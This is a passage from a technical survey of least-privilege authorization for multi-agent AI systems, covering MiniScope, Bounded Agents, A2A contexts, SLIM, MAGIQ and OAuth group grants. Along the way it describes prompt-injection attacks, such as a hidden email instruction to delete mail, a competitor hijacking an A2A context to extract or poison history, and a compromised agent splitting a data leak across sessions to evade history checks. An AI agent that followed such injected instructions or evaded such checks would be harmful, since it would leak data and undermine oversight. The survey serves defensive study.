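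A better classifier might not help much. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, and Noyan argues that such permissions are too coarse. If the permission covers either the whole database or nothing, the reporting agent cannot read its forty approved records without also getting access to the payroll, however good the classifier is. Noyan suggests splitting the permission by the sensitivity of the data.

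All the tasks were also legitimate, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when somebody tries to mislead the classifier. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much authority if an attacker has altered the task description. This matters more once agents delegate, because the reviewing agent's task description comes from the firm's agent, which may already have read a hidden instruction.

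### Choosing permissions for a plan

A task description says what somebody wants, but not which operations will achieve it. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan instead. Their system runs outside the model and works roughly like this:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make, such as reading a message and sending a reply.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that permits those calls, taking account of scopes the user has already granted.
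3. If the plan needs more, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow the scope once, for this session, or always, or refuse it.
4. The agent makes its calls with a session token. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes and adds the user's real credentials only if they permit it.

For step 2, MiniScope uses the services' public documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each call. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. MiniScope therefore solves a small optimisation problem. Let *xᵥ* be 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. It then chooses the values that

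*minimise Σ cost(v) · xᵥ*

on the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it permits, though developers can substitute another measure.

In one example, a user asks an agent to answer an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask the user for permission to send and delete messages. A user who notices the deletion can refuse, but the request covers both actions, so refusing also stops the reply.

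Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also asked language models to choose the scopes, given the plans and documentation. Models from three leading companies found the smallest set of scopes in 70 to 83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20 to 34%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better, but MiniScope's optimisation is also cheaper. It added 1 to 6% to the running time, whereas asking a model about a plan involving several applications cost about six cents per request.

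They also found excess permissions in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but it requested scopes that covered 50 calls, including calls that change and delete emails. Scopes covering 32 calls would have been enough. This was one of six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined.

MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes a service offers. Under a general permission to send mail, it would still let the report go to Bob. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking recipients as an extension, which they leave optional because it would mean more questions for the user.

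Another difficulty is that a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables for Google's services and Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations and looked for grants that were sufficient for each task and couldn't be made narrower. Between 29.8 and 33.3% of the generated Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the generated Google tasks had at least two such grants, neither of which contained the other.

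For example, reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, requires one of two scopes. One permits 286 operations, of which 144 change something. The other is nominally read-only and permits 565 operations, of which Xu counts 61 as changes. A solver that minimises the number of operations, as MiniScope does by default, would choose the first. A firm that worries more about damage than snooping might prefer the second.

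Xu also asked six leading models to choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, which would be a nearly perfect score on most tests of excess privilege. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That seems right for sensitive tasks, but few people would want to compare two lists of several hundred operations each time an agent sends an email.

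### When the plan is still incomplete

MiniScope needs a plan before it can choose permissions, but an agent often has to read some records before it can finish the plan. If the firm grants everything the agent might need, the permissions are again almost as broad as those of a job role.

Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The agent first gets limited permission to explore, then uses what it learns to look for a plan within its current grant, and asks for more authority only if it can't find one. In a test by Xu, small grants rarely added up to more authority than one well-chosen grant. The test used 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight operations, each within one Google service. Choosing the narrowest sufficient grant at every step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5% of cases. Other services may do worse, because Google's scopes are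 unusually fine-grained. Even so, the main drawback of staging is probably the interruptions.

Stages don't help if the agent picks a needlessly intrusive plan. In the report task, the agent can analyse the records on the firm's machines or send a larger dataset to a hosted service. Every permission in the hosted plan may be essential to that plan, so a solver would approve them all, even though the local plan would produce an equally good report without the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the comparison to start earlier. If *A(π)* is the authority that plan *π* needs and *G* is the authority already granted, the agent should look among the plans that are good enough for one where

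*A(π) ⊆ G*

If there is none, it can ask for a specific addition, offer a more modest result or ask the user what matters most.

Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job unless prompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario evaluation in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. The paper attributes this to privilege usually mattering only when the agent tries to act, not when it plans. Telling the planner the risk of each permission should help, but a hidden instruction can mislead the planner, so an enforcement point still has to check its choices against *G*.

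### Rules, models and users

Software rules, a language model or the user can set the scope, and each tends to fail differently.

| Who sets the scope | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written rules | Text that the agent reads can't change them | Somebody has to foresee the task |
| A model | It can handle tasks that nobody foresaw | It makes mistakes, and an attacker may mislead it |
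| The user | The user knows what the task is for | Frequent questions lead to careless approval |

Progent, an example of the first approach, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against written rules, so the same call always gets the same answer under the same rules. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes this as a genuine guarantee at the boundary where the rules apply, but notes that a call can satisfy the rules even when the evidence behind it is out of date.

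The same paper cites a study in which leading models left out permissions a task needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones. Making such a model stricter or more lenient would reduce one kind of error and probably increase the other. Noyan's classifier also made both kinds of error, at one setting granting something unnecessary in 23% of tasks and withholding something necessary in 21%.

Attackers can also target a model that picks the scope. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may describe a broader task than the user intended. One defence is to set the scope before the model reads anything risky. In CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts the maximum authority for the whole task before it has access to any files or tool output. Sub-agents can receive only authority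 within that maximum. An instruction hidden in one of the firm's records would therefore come too late to raise the maximum. The drawback is that the model must choose when it has the least information about the task. This defence also doesn't protect against an instruction hidden in text that the user pasted into the request.

*MasDrift* (2026) settles clear cases with fixed rules and uses a separate model only for the remaining calls. The model judges whether each call stays within the authorised object, content, operation and recipient. It receives only the relevant rule, the tool's public description and the call's arguments. If it fails to answer, the system records the case as uncertain and doesn't treat the failure as permission.

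Zhu and colleagues simulated about three months of Gmail requests from users with four different attitudes to security. The system had to ask for confirmation on 18 to 60% of requests, depending on the attitude. Because the users were simulated, the experiment measures how many confirmation prompts people would get, but not whether they would read them.

The safest approach seems to be to set the outer limit with rules, have a model narrow permissions within it, and require the user to approve any expansion. If the model chooses badly, it may then waste work or leave the agent with more permissions than it needs, but it can't grant more than the rules allow.

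### How permitted actions add up to a forbidden one

Even a well-chosen scope can allow harm through a combination of actions. If the firm's agent may both read confidential records and send mail outside the firm, it can send the records to a stranger, which neither permission alone would allow. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the safeguard against this "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release them. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Noyan cites, calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", because the untrusted text can contain an instruction to leak the data.

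Noyan's third layer is meant to break up such pairs before the task begins. It had no effect when the classifier was working, since the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier and applied the rules to the role ceilings. The rules reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6%, but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair that triggered the rule, so the agent lost one permission only because its role also included the other.

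Noyan concludes that the system should wait until the agent uses one permission and then block the other, but didn't test this. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) presents and tests such a system, the Agentic Principal Chain. It keeps a history for each session, here meaning a bounded period of work on one task by one or more agents.

### Scopes, budgets and history in Bounded Agents

Each agent in Muruaga's system has a scope with four parts:

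*S = (R, A, D, X)*

*R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the pairs of action types that may not both occur in the session. When one agent delegates to another, the infrastructure combines the first agent's scope with the scope allowed for the second agent's role:

*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

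The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, so its permissions can't grow, as under the subset rule. It also inherits every forbidden pair from each scope, so that list can't shrink.

Keeping resources and actions in separate lists can permit more than the task requires. If the reviewing agent may read the approved records and edit the draft, then *R* contains the records and the draft, and *A* contains reading and editing. On their own, these lists would also let the agent edit the records. To prevent this, the firm would need Muruaga's optional table, which assigns actions to particular resources.

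Muruaga also sets budgets for six things: handovers, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, movement between domains, computing cost, and potential damage, measured by a cumulative score called the blast radius. In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an external email 0.78. Whatever the parent agent has already used also counts against the new agent's budgets. Suppose the firm's agent has a blast radius limit of 1.0 and has used 0.2. The remaining 0.8 is enough for one external email. With the default reduction of 30% per handover, the reviewing agent gets a limit of 0.7 with 0.2 already used. It has 0.5 left, which is enough to use the shared document but not to send the email.

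Muruaga proves that each agent in a chain can affect only resources that its parent could still affect. This holds because, along the chain, the set *R* can't grow, the limit can't rise, and the amount already used can't fall.

Before each action, an enforcement point outside the model confirms the agent's identity and checks that the action is within scope and budgets, involves no forbidden pair, and fits the declared purpose. It also checks that the request belongs to this task and policy version, that any approval needed for a high-impact action has been given, and that the audit log is working. If any check fails, it blocks the action.

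The theorem on forbidden combinations rests on these assumptions:

- Every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types.
- For every forbidden outcome, *X* contains at least one such pair.
- The enforcement point admits actions one at a time, and *X* stays the same throughout the session.

Under these conditions, no sequence of admitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Any sequence that did would have to include both action types from a pair in *X*. The first would already be in the history when the enforcement point checked the second, so the enforcement point would block the second.

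Forbidding pairs of actions doesn't prevent every leak. An agent might read a confidential record, copy it into a new file and share that file through an internal message, without any two of these steps forming a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore also lets sequences of three or more action types be forbidden. The enforcement point blocks any action that would complete a forbidden sequence, even if other actions came in between.

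The report task shows a limit of the theorem, because the agent must read confidential records and then send something outside the firm. A rule against that pair of actions would block the report. Muruaga lets the person who starts the session exempt a pair by declaring that the task needs both actions. The theorem then no longer covers leaks through that pair, which are the leaks the firm cares about most here. Finer action types would help, since the firm could let the agent read approved records but no other confidential ones. But the agent could still send Alice the approved records themselves instead of the summary, unless something else checked the content.

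### What the tests found

Muruaga first used InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. The test assumes that the agent always attempts the attacker's action, so the 100% success rate without protection follows from that assumption and doesn't measure how often real agents obey.

| Attack | No protection | One forbidden pair left out | Complete list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
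| Data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 39.9% | 0% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 82.0% | 60.4% |

The system blocked every data-stealing case when the list was complete. Most direct-harm attacks still succeeded, because they need only one permitted action. For instance, an agent allowed to make payments can pay the wrong account. Limits on arguments, such as those in Attenuating Authorization Tokens, could stop some of these attacks, but Muruaga leaves them to other systems.

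The middle column shows that when Muruaga left out a single pair, almost two in five data-stealing attacks got through. The lists in these tests were short, with three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences for each setting, so a firm could plausibly write one. But it can check the list only against the bad outcomes it has thought of. The tools also have to be labelled correctly. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the test's classification labelled two data-exporting tools as ordinary writing.

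Muruaga then used AgentDojo, a benchmark with live agents in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack settings. To imitate a fully compromised model, the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rate of attempts to send data or money to an attacker fell from 75–100% to zero in every setting. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for unwanted changes from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event during a calendar task. The other four deleted files, because the list didn't forbid deleting after reading.

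This protection made the agents less useful. In 949 combinations of task and attack, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Banking tasks had the largest drop when the system refused, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as the theorem predicts on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence that a firm needs this particular mechanism. In a matched comparison, Progent with hand-written rules also let no attacks through, and its task success was 1.6 points higher on average, which Muruaga treats as equivalent. However, Progent's result doesn't come with a theorem about combinations, and the benchmarks contain few long chains of agents, where inherited scopes and budgets should matter most. Muruaga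 separately tested 99 such chains, with two to eight handovers, and all behaved as expected, but these were the author's own scenarios.

### History in a large population

Admitting actions one at a time is easy with a single agent, but when many agents share a session, two requests can arrive together. For example, one agent may ask to read a confidential record while another asks to send mail outside. If two copies of the enforcement point handle these requests simultaneously, each checks a history that lacks the other action and allows its own. To prevent this, the system must check the history and add to it in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang require the same for shared budgets, where the system must reserve part of the remaining amount before an agent can spend it.

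Muruaga's checks took a median of 0.05 milliseconds on an idle laptop, but that excludes network delays and the time needed to write to a remote log. If each decision held up the queue for 5 milliseconds, the whole session could handle 200 actions per second. A thousand agents would then each get one action every five seconds, and adding more agents would lengthen the wait.

Budgets also need care, because the blast-radius theorem compares an agent only with its parent, not with other agents working in parallel. If fifty reviewers each inherit the same remaining budget, together they can spend fifty times that amount unless they draw on one shared total.

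A shared history can also block too much. Suppose each of 500 agents in a session has an independent 1% chance of opening a confidential record. The chance that at least one opens a record is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the session forbids combining access to confidential records with sending mail outside, one agent opening a record stops all 500 from sending outside mail, including those that never saw the record. An operator would therefore have a strong incentive to split the agents into smaller sessions.

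But dividing the work between sessions removes the protection, because each history covers only one session. An agent in one session can read the confidential records and save a summary in a shared folder, and an agent in another session can then open the summary and mail it to Bob. Each history contains only half of the forbidden pair, so both enforcement points allow the action. Muruaga tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the system, and only this one succeeded. The system allows it by design, since its threat model assumes that an attacker can't operate across sessions. That assumption is reasonable for a handful of sessions started by people, but much less so for thousands started by software. If agents can open sessions themselves, a compromised agent can split the work without outside help.

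Muruaga proposes a remedy for future work, a lasting record that connects actions in different sessions. Another approach attaches the restriction to the data as a label, so that the summary in the shared folder stays confidential whoever opens it. Zhou and Zhang describe several such systems, including GAAP, which keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. These systems depend on the data keeping its labels at every step, and a label is easily lost when an agent restates a figure in its own words or passes it to another company's system.

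A firm can also look for dangerous combinations of permissions before it starts any agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how permissions held by different agents could combine across an organisation, and adding approvals or reducing permissions where they could do harm. Such an analysis could find that one agent can read confidential records and then write to the shared folder, and that another can read the folder and send mail. The firm could then close the folder to one of them, which would block this route however many sessions they used.

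## What should joining a shared session let an agent do?

For agents, a session is a period of joint work with recorded members, an end, and shared state such as a draft or a conversation history. Joining one can let an agent receive the messages, read or change the shared state, or act outside the session, for example by sending mail, but few members need all of these permissions. People usually accept that anyone invited to a group chat can see everything in it. If agents likewise get access to everything in a session by joining, closing a shared folder to one of them is harder than if the folder has its own permissions.

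### Messages, shared state and authority to act

Suppose the firm opens a session for the report and invites the reviewing agent, the checking agent and a mail service that will deliver the result. Their needs differ a good deal:

| Member | Messages it receives | Shared state | Actions outside the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm's agent | All | Edit the draft, read comments | Request delivery to Alice |
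| Reviewing agent | Those about the review | Read the draft, add comments | None |
| Checking agent | Questions about the tables | Read the tables | None |
| Mail service | The delivery request | Read the final version | Send it to Alice |

If the checking agent received every message, it would see much of the text that the document store blocks it from reading, because the other agents quote the draft when they discuss it.

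Changing the shared state needs a different check from reading it. The reviewing agent has to read the draft, but if it could also edit the draft, it could insert a false figure just before delivery. The mail service would then send the altered report to Alice under a valid permission, even though the reviewing agent has no permission to send anything.

The mail service takes the action with the largest consequences, but it needs to read very little. If permissions were ranked, so that an administrator could do everything an ordinary member can, the firm would have to show the mail service the whole discussion just to let it send one file. A session therefore needs separate permissions for messages, state and outside actions.

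The checks also belong in different places. A messaging system can control who receives a message, but it will deliver "please send this to Bob" like any other message. The mail service has to refuse that request, even from a member of the session, and it can do so only if the permission it checks names Alice as the sole recipient.

### Tasks and contexts in A2A

In A2A, a taskId identifies a single task, such as checking the tables, and a contextId groups related tasks and messages. In the usual pattern, as Microsoft describes it, the remote agent assigns the contextId at first contact and the client sends it back on later turns. The whole review could be one context, with separate tasks for the first draft, the tables and the second draft.

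Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, only the agent doing the work can create a taskId, but it may accept a contextId created by the client. The agent may also keep a conversation history for each context, which new tasks in that context can draw on. To start such a task, a client sends a message with the existing contextId and no taskId. The agent must reject a message whose taskId and contextId don't match.

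That last check ensures that the two identifiers belong together, but not that the caller is allowed in the context. Lotfi and colleagues found that the A2A specification ties each task to the authenticated client that created it, but gives a context no field for its creator and no access rule of its own. An authenticated client that knows the contextId may therefore be able to enter the context.

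Suppose the reviewing company also works for one of the firm's competitors. The competitor's agent learns the contextId of the firm's review and sends a message that includes it, asking for a summary of the main concerns so far. The reviewing agent opens a new task in that context and answers from the firm's history. The competitor can also add a false statement, such as that all the figures are in thousands of euros, and the reviewing agent may rely on it in its next comments to the firm.

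A2A's protection for tasks doesn't prevent this. The protocol's operation for listing tasks, which a client can filter by context, must return only the tasks that the caller may see, so the competitor would get an empty list. But the competitor could still get much of the same information by asking a question, because the model answering it has the history in its input.

The attacker needs the identifier, and a long random one is practically impossible to guess, but software rarely treats identifiers as secrets. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers by Ghumare (2026), sensibly recommends labelling monitoring records with both the taskId and the contextId, which shows the identifiers to anyone who can read those records. An identifier chosen by a client, such as "annual-report-review", might be easy to guess. Google Cloud's *Message*, a reference page for developers, lets a client supply a contextId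 "if it knows the context", a condition an attacker can meet by reading or guessing the identifier.

### An owner for every context

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the agent holding a context should record the authenticated client that created it. If a caller names a context it neither owns nor has permission to join, the agent must return an authorization error without using any of the context's state. The owner can let others join, so group work is still possible. The firm could add the checking agent to the review, while the competitor would get an error even if it had the right identifier.

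The researchers tested the rule in Alloy, as they did their repair for skill claims. Alloy found a way into another client's context with A2A's existing protections alone, but found none with the ownership rule. This is strong evidence of a gap in the specification, but it doesn't show how many working agents have the flaw, because developers can add an ownership check themselves. The researchers leave tests of live agents to future work.

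The ownership rule also can't distinguish between agents that authenticate with the same credentials. If all of the firm's agents use the same API key, the reviewing company sees one client, and any of those agents can enter the context. The rule controls who can enter a context but not what they may do there, so a participant whom the owner has properly authorised can still add the false statement about thousands of euros.

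A2A doesn't seem to have adopted the rule yet. Lotfi and colleagues reported this gap along with the loss of identity, and a fix is still in progress. A2A version 1.0.1 came out in May 2026. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an August post from an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents, describes checks on access to tasks in that version but no ownership of contexts. AGNTCY interprets the current authorization rule as covering every A2A operation, whereas Lotfi and colleagues think it covers only operations on tasks. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the specification lets each agent define its own boundaries, and a developer can comply whether or not those boundaries include contexts.

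MCP, which connects agents to tools, has moved away from sessions in the protocol itself. Lotfi and colleagues mention that a release candidate under review in mid-2026 introduced a fully stateless core. In a stateless protocol, a server doesn't have to keep a record of a client between requests, so it has no session to treat as proof of permission. A tool may still keep its own state, though. If an analysis service saves a half-finished calculation between calls, the agent has to send the calculation's identifier to continue it, and the service has to check that the calculation belongs to that agent's task. Without this check, the identifier would have the same weakness as a contextId.

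### Authority for one action within a task

A2A is stricter about authority to act. Ghumare and AGNTCY both stress that an agent gains no authority just by pausing its task to ask for it. The agent also can't assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task. If the employee lets the checking agent open one source record, a follow-up message about another record may need a new approval. But A2A leaves the scope and duration of each approval to whoever builds the agent or issues the credential.

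AGNTCY's identity service offers part of an answer. An administrator lists the tools that an agent may call and can require approval for some of them. When the agent calls a tool that needs approval, the service stops the call and sends a notification to a registered device, showing the caller, the agent or service it is calling, and the tool. The service checks its rules at every call, so a change to them can take effect immediately. However, an agent's rules are the same in every session.

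AGNTCY has also sketched a token for a single task, but its service doesn't issue it yet. The token would list the taskId, the contextId, the person, the chain of agents, the holder's key, and the permitted action and resource. With it, the checking agent could open one record during the firm's review, but couldn't use that permission for another customer or for a later review by the same firm.

A2A messages also make it hard to tell which operation the sender is requesting. A call to an MCP tool includes the tool's name, which an enforcement point can check against a list. An A2A message has no field for the operation, so the receiving agent infers it from ordinary text. "Have a look at the tables" could be a request to check them or to correct them. AGNTCY proposes an optional field in which the sender declares the intended operation. The declaration could only narrow what the sender may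 already request, since otherwise any sender could gain a permission by declaring it. The field would help a policy engine, but the receiving agent would still have to compare the declaration with the text.

### A group session in SLIM

Most A2A exchanges involve two agents, and a larger group needs a way to reach everyone. AGNTCY's messaging protocol, SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging), provides group sessions in which every message goes to all current members. One member, the moderator, created the session and is the only one who can invite or remove others. SLIM can also encrypt the group's messages with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted groups. In AGNTCY's *Groups*, a page of the SLIM documentation, adding a member to an encrypted session works like this:

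1. The moderator finds the reviewing agent by name and sends it an invitation.
2. The agent subscribes to the group's channel and replies with the key material that MLS needs to add it.
3. The moderator updates the group's keys and announces the new member to everyone already in the group.
4. Each of them updates its own copy of the membership and keys, then acknowledges the change.
5. The moderator sends the reviewing agent a welcome message, which it uses to set up its own copy.

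Removal also starts with an announcement and new keys, and then the moderator tells the agent to leave. If the moderator closes the session or is no longer part of it, the session ends for everyone.

These acknowledgements keep the members' lists consistent, but their number grows much faster than the group. If a moderator builds a group of 20 by inviting 19 agents one at a time, and everyone stays online, the existing members send 0 + 1 + ... + 18 = 171 acknowledgements in step 4. For a group of 1,000, the total is 498,501. A very large population would probably do better with many small sessions, each for one task. Fewer agents would also see each message.

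The moderator is an attractive target because it controls who joins the session. If the firm's own agent is the moderator and follows a hidden instruction to invite an outsider, the protocol will treat the invitation as legitimate. SLIM also lets a dedicated service called the Channel Manager act as moderator, which is better for a sensitive session because it keeps the membership list outside the language model.

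### What group encryption secures

With MLS enabled, members encrypt each message before sending it, so the nodes that route it can't read it. The keys change whenever a member joins or leaves, so the reviewing agent can't read new messages after it's removed, and a checking agent that joins late can't decrypt earlier ones.

The reviewing agent still has any draft it has already received, and it can forward that draft to anyone while it is a member. The late arrival may be able to learn the earlier discussion by asking another member for a summary. MLS does not determine whether a member is allowed to edit the draft or ask the mail service to send it.

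*Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026), the November draft of the specification, leaves authentication and authorization to the application instead of handling them in the messaging layer. MLS encryption is optional. Without it, the routing nodes could read the messages, and they deliver to everything that subscribes to the channel's name, so a deployment would need another way to keep strangers from subscribing. An agent's SLIM name ends in an identifier derived from its identity, but Muscariello and colleagues warn that this identifier only helps route messages and does not prove identity. Proving identity takes a separate check, which is also optional. A firm that works with outside companies should turn on both the encryption and the identity check, because a SLIM name that starts with the reviewing company's name doesn't prove that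 the agent belongs to it.

A member that goes offline, unlike one that leaves, keeps its place in the session. It misses key changes while it is away, but it can return without a new invitation. This is convenient for an agent that wakes up once an hour, but it also lets a reviewing agent that has finished its work and shut down return a week later, unless the moderator removes it.

When AGNTCY released SLIM 1.0 in February 2026, A2A messages could travel over SLIM only between pairs of agents, and group support was still to come. Even with group support, SLIM's membership list wouldn't automatically control who could enter an A2A context. The firm could remove the reviewing agent from the SLIM group, but if the context had no owner, the agent might still be able to enter it using the context's identifier.

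SLIM also sends every message in a group to every member. To keep the checking agent out of the general discussion, the firm would have to open a second session for the tables.

### Message and time budgets in MAGIQ

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) puts limits on the session itself. Like SAGA, the contact registry that two of the researchers had worked on, it has a central Provider and lists of permitted contacts. It adds budgets for the number of sessions, the messages in each session, and the time an agent may remain active. It uses cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

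A session in MAGIQ connects two authenticated agents, each with its own budgets. If the firm's agent may send 30 messages and the reviewing agent 20, the limit for the session is the smaller number:

*Q = min(30, 20) = 20*

The same rule applies to time if both agents are honest. If one is compromised, the smaller message limit still holds, but only the honest agent's clock is reliable. If the firm's agent allows 60 minutes and the reviewing agent 45, a compromised reviewing agent could keep the session going for the full 60. If both are compromised, MAGIQ doesn't guarantee either limit.

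The message count relies on a hash chain. This works because a hash function is practically impossible to run backwards. An agent with a budget of three messages starts with a secret value *s₀* and calculates:

*s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), s₃ = H(s₂)*

The user's software signs *s₃* together with the number 3. The agent reveals *s₂* with its first message, and the other agent checks that *H(s₂)* equals the signed *s₃*. The agent reveals *s₁* with its second message and *s₀* with its third. It then has nothing left to reveal, so the other agent rejects a fourth message. The real calculation also includes the session's identifier and the other agent's name, so the agent can't reuse the chain in another session.

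For group work, one coordinating agent holds a separate two-way session with each of the others, and the sessions share a total budget. If the firm allows 200 messages for 20 reviewing agents, the coordinator could prepare 20 chains of ten messages each. The user's software combines the ends of the chains into one fingerprint and signs it once instead of 20 times. Each reviewing agent then needs only a few more fingerprints to check that its chain belongs to the set.

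This prevents fifty reviewers from each inheriting the full remaining budget, at least for messages. It also suits the report task better than a single SLIM channel in one respect, because the coordinator can choose what to tell each agent. But if a reviewing agent needs only two of its ten messages, the coordinator can't simply transfer the other eight to another agent, because each chain belongs to one session.

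A message budget can stop an agent from flooding another with requests, but it doesn't limit the harm a single message can do, such as sending out the entire draft.

Avizheh and colleagues also want every message to be attributable to its sender. Their protocol seems to show more clearly how many messages an agent sent than what it wrote. After the opening message, the agents protect the text with an HMAC whose key they both know. The reviewing agent could therefore keep a value revealed by the firm's agent, attach different text and calculate a matching HMAC. An outsider might be unable to tell which version is genuine, much as the insurer couldn't tell who had approved EUR 9,000. Settling a dispute about wording would require a digital signature on each message.

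The formal security proofs assume that users are honest, that their signing software runs on protected hardware, and that the Provider follows the protocol, although it may try to learn from the data it sees. The last assumption matters because Laws and colleagues had already shown what a dishonest Provider could do in SAGA.

### One grant for a group of twenty

The reviewing agents also need tokens, because messages and budgets don't give them access to the draft. Suppose a lead agent coordinates 20 reviewing agents, each responsible for two pages of the 40-page draft. With separate grants, each reviewing agent requests its own token from the authorization server. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the lead agent make one request for all of them.

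Their draft, an experimental proposal from Huawei that expires on 31 December 2026, describes several ways to do this. If the lead agent knows all the members in advance, the server can issue one token that lists each member and its permissions, and the lead can give each member only its own part. If the lead chooses members during the work, the server can issue a token for the task, and the lead signs a credential for each agent it picks. In either case, an optional mode adds a group token that limits the group's permissions and a narrower token for each member.

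| Arrangement | Token requests | Pages one compromised reviewing agent can open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate grants | 20 | 2 |
| One list of permissions, with each member's part separated | 1 | 2 |
| One token for the whole review, plus signed credentials | 1 | 40 |
| A group token and 20 member tokens | 1 | 2 |

The middle rows differ because the signed credential in the third arrangement proves that the lead chose the agent for the task, while the token permits everything the task needs. The lead could instead request a token for each pair of pages, but that would again take 20 requests. In the second arrangement, the document store should also check which member is asking, because a member that obtained the complete list could otherwise try to use another member's permissions.

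If each of the 20 agents has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The expected exposure is about 7.3 pages if every agent can open the whole draft, compared with 0.4 if each can open only its own two pages. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because twenty copies of the same model that read the same hidden instruction may all follow it. Together they can then open all 40 pages, even if each can open only two.

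Saving 19 requests is a modest benefit, because in the last arrangement the server still has to determine 20 sets of permissions and issue 21 tokens. A better reason for a group grant is that the server can limit the agents' combined use. If the firm wants no more than 100 page reads in total, the server can give each agent five. With separate grants, the server may be unable to link the 20 requests to the same job.

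The drawback of a group token plus member tokens is that the lead agent becomes more powerful, because it receives all the tokens and passes them on. Song and colleagues discuss a compromised member in their security section but not a compromised lead. The server could tie each member token to that member's own key, so that the lead could deliver the token but not use it. With this addition, the design seems the best of the four for the report task. If the lead picks members during the task, the firm should also control whom it may pick, because a signed credential from a compromised lead is as valid as any other.

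### A record for the session

The firm can keep these permissions together in a session record. For the original report task, with its single reviewing agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Review the report based on the 40 approved records and deliver it to Alice |
| Owner | The employee who set the task, acting through the firm's session service |
| Members and roles | The firm's agent writes; the reviewing agent comments; the checking agent reads tables; the mail service delivers |
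| Limits | 200 messages and 100 page reads in total; one delivery, to Alice only |
| Expiry | 17:00, or after 30 minutes without an answer to a request for approval |
| Closing steps | Refuse new work, revoke tokens, remove members, delete the shared context, keep the log |

Each role should list the messages, state and actions it covers, as in the table of members. The messaging system, the document store and the mail service check their own parts of the record. Members can't edit the record, and only the owner can approve a new member or a broader role.

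The purpose is written for people to read. AGNTCY points out that an approver needs to see both the original objective and the specific action an agent now wants to take, but that software can't reliably compare an action with a free-text objective. The firm should therefore put anything it wants to enforce under roles or limits. For example, "Deliver it to Alice" affects the mail service only if it is set as a restriction on the recipient.

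The employee is a better owner than the agent that opened the session, because that agent may shut down as soon as it finishes writing. If it owned the session, there might be nobody left to remove the reviewing agent or approve a replacement. Because the employee acts through a service, they also don't have to be online whenever a member's connection fails.

A2A sets no time limit on a task that has paused for input or authorization, which is another weakness that Lotfi and colleagues confirmed. The firm's 30-minute rule adds a limit. Without it, someone at the firm could close their laptop with a request unanswered and leave the task open indefinitely.

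The firm's own systems can carry out most of the steps for closing the session. Deleting the shared context is harder, because the reviewing company's agent may hold a separate copy of the conversation. The firm can ask the company to delete that copy and make this a contractual obligation, but the session service can't confirm that the copy is gone.

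## How is authority withdrawn, and its use traced, across many agents?

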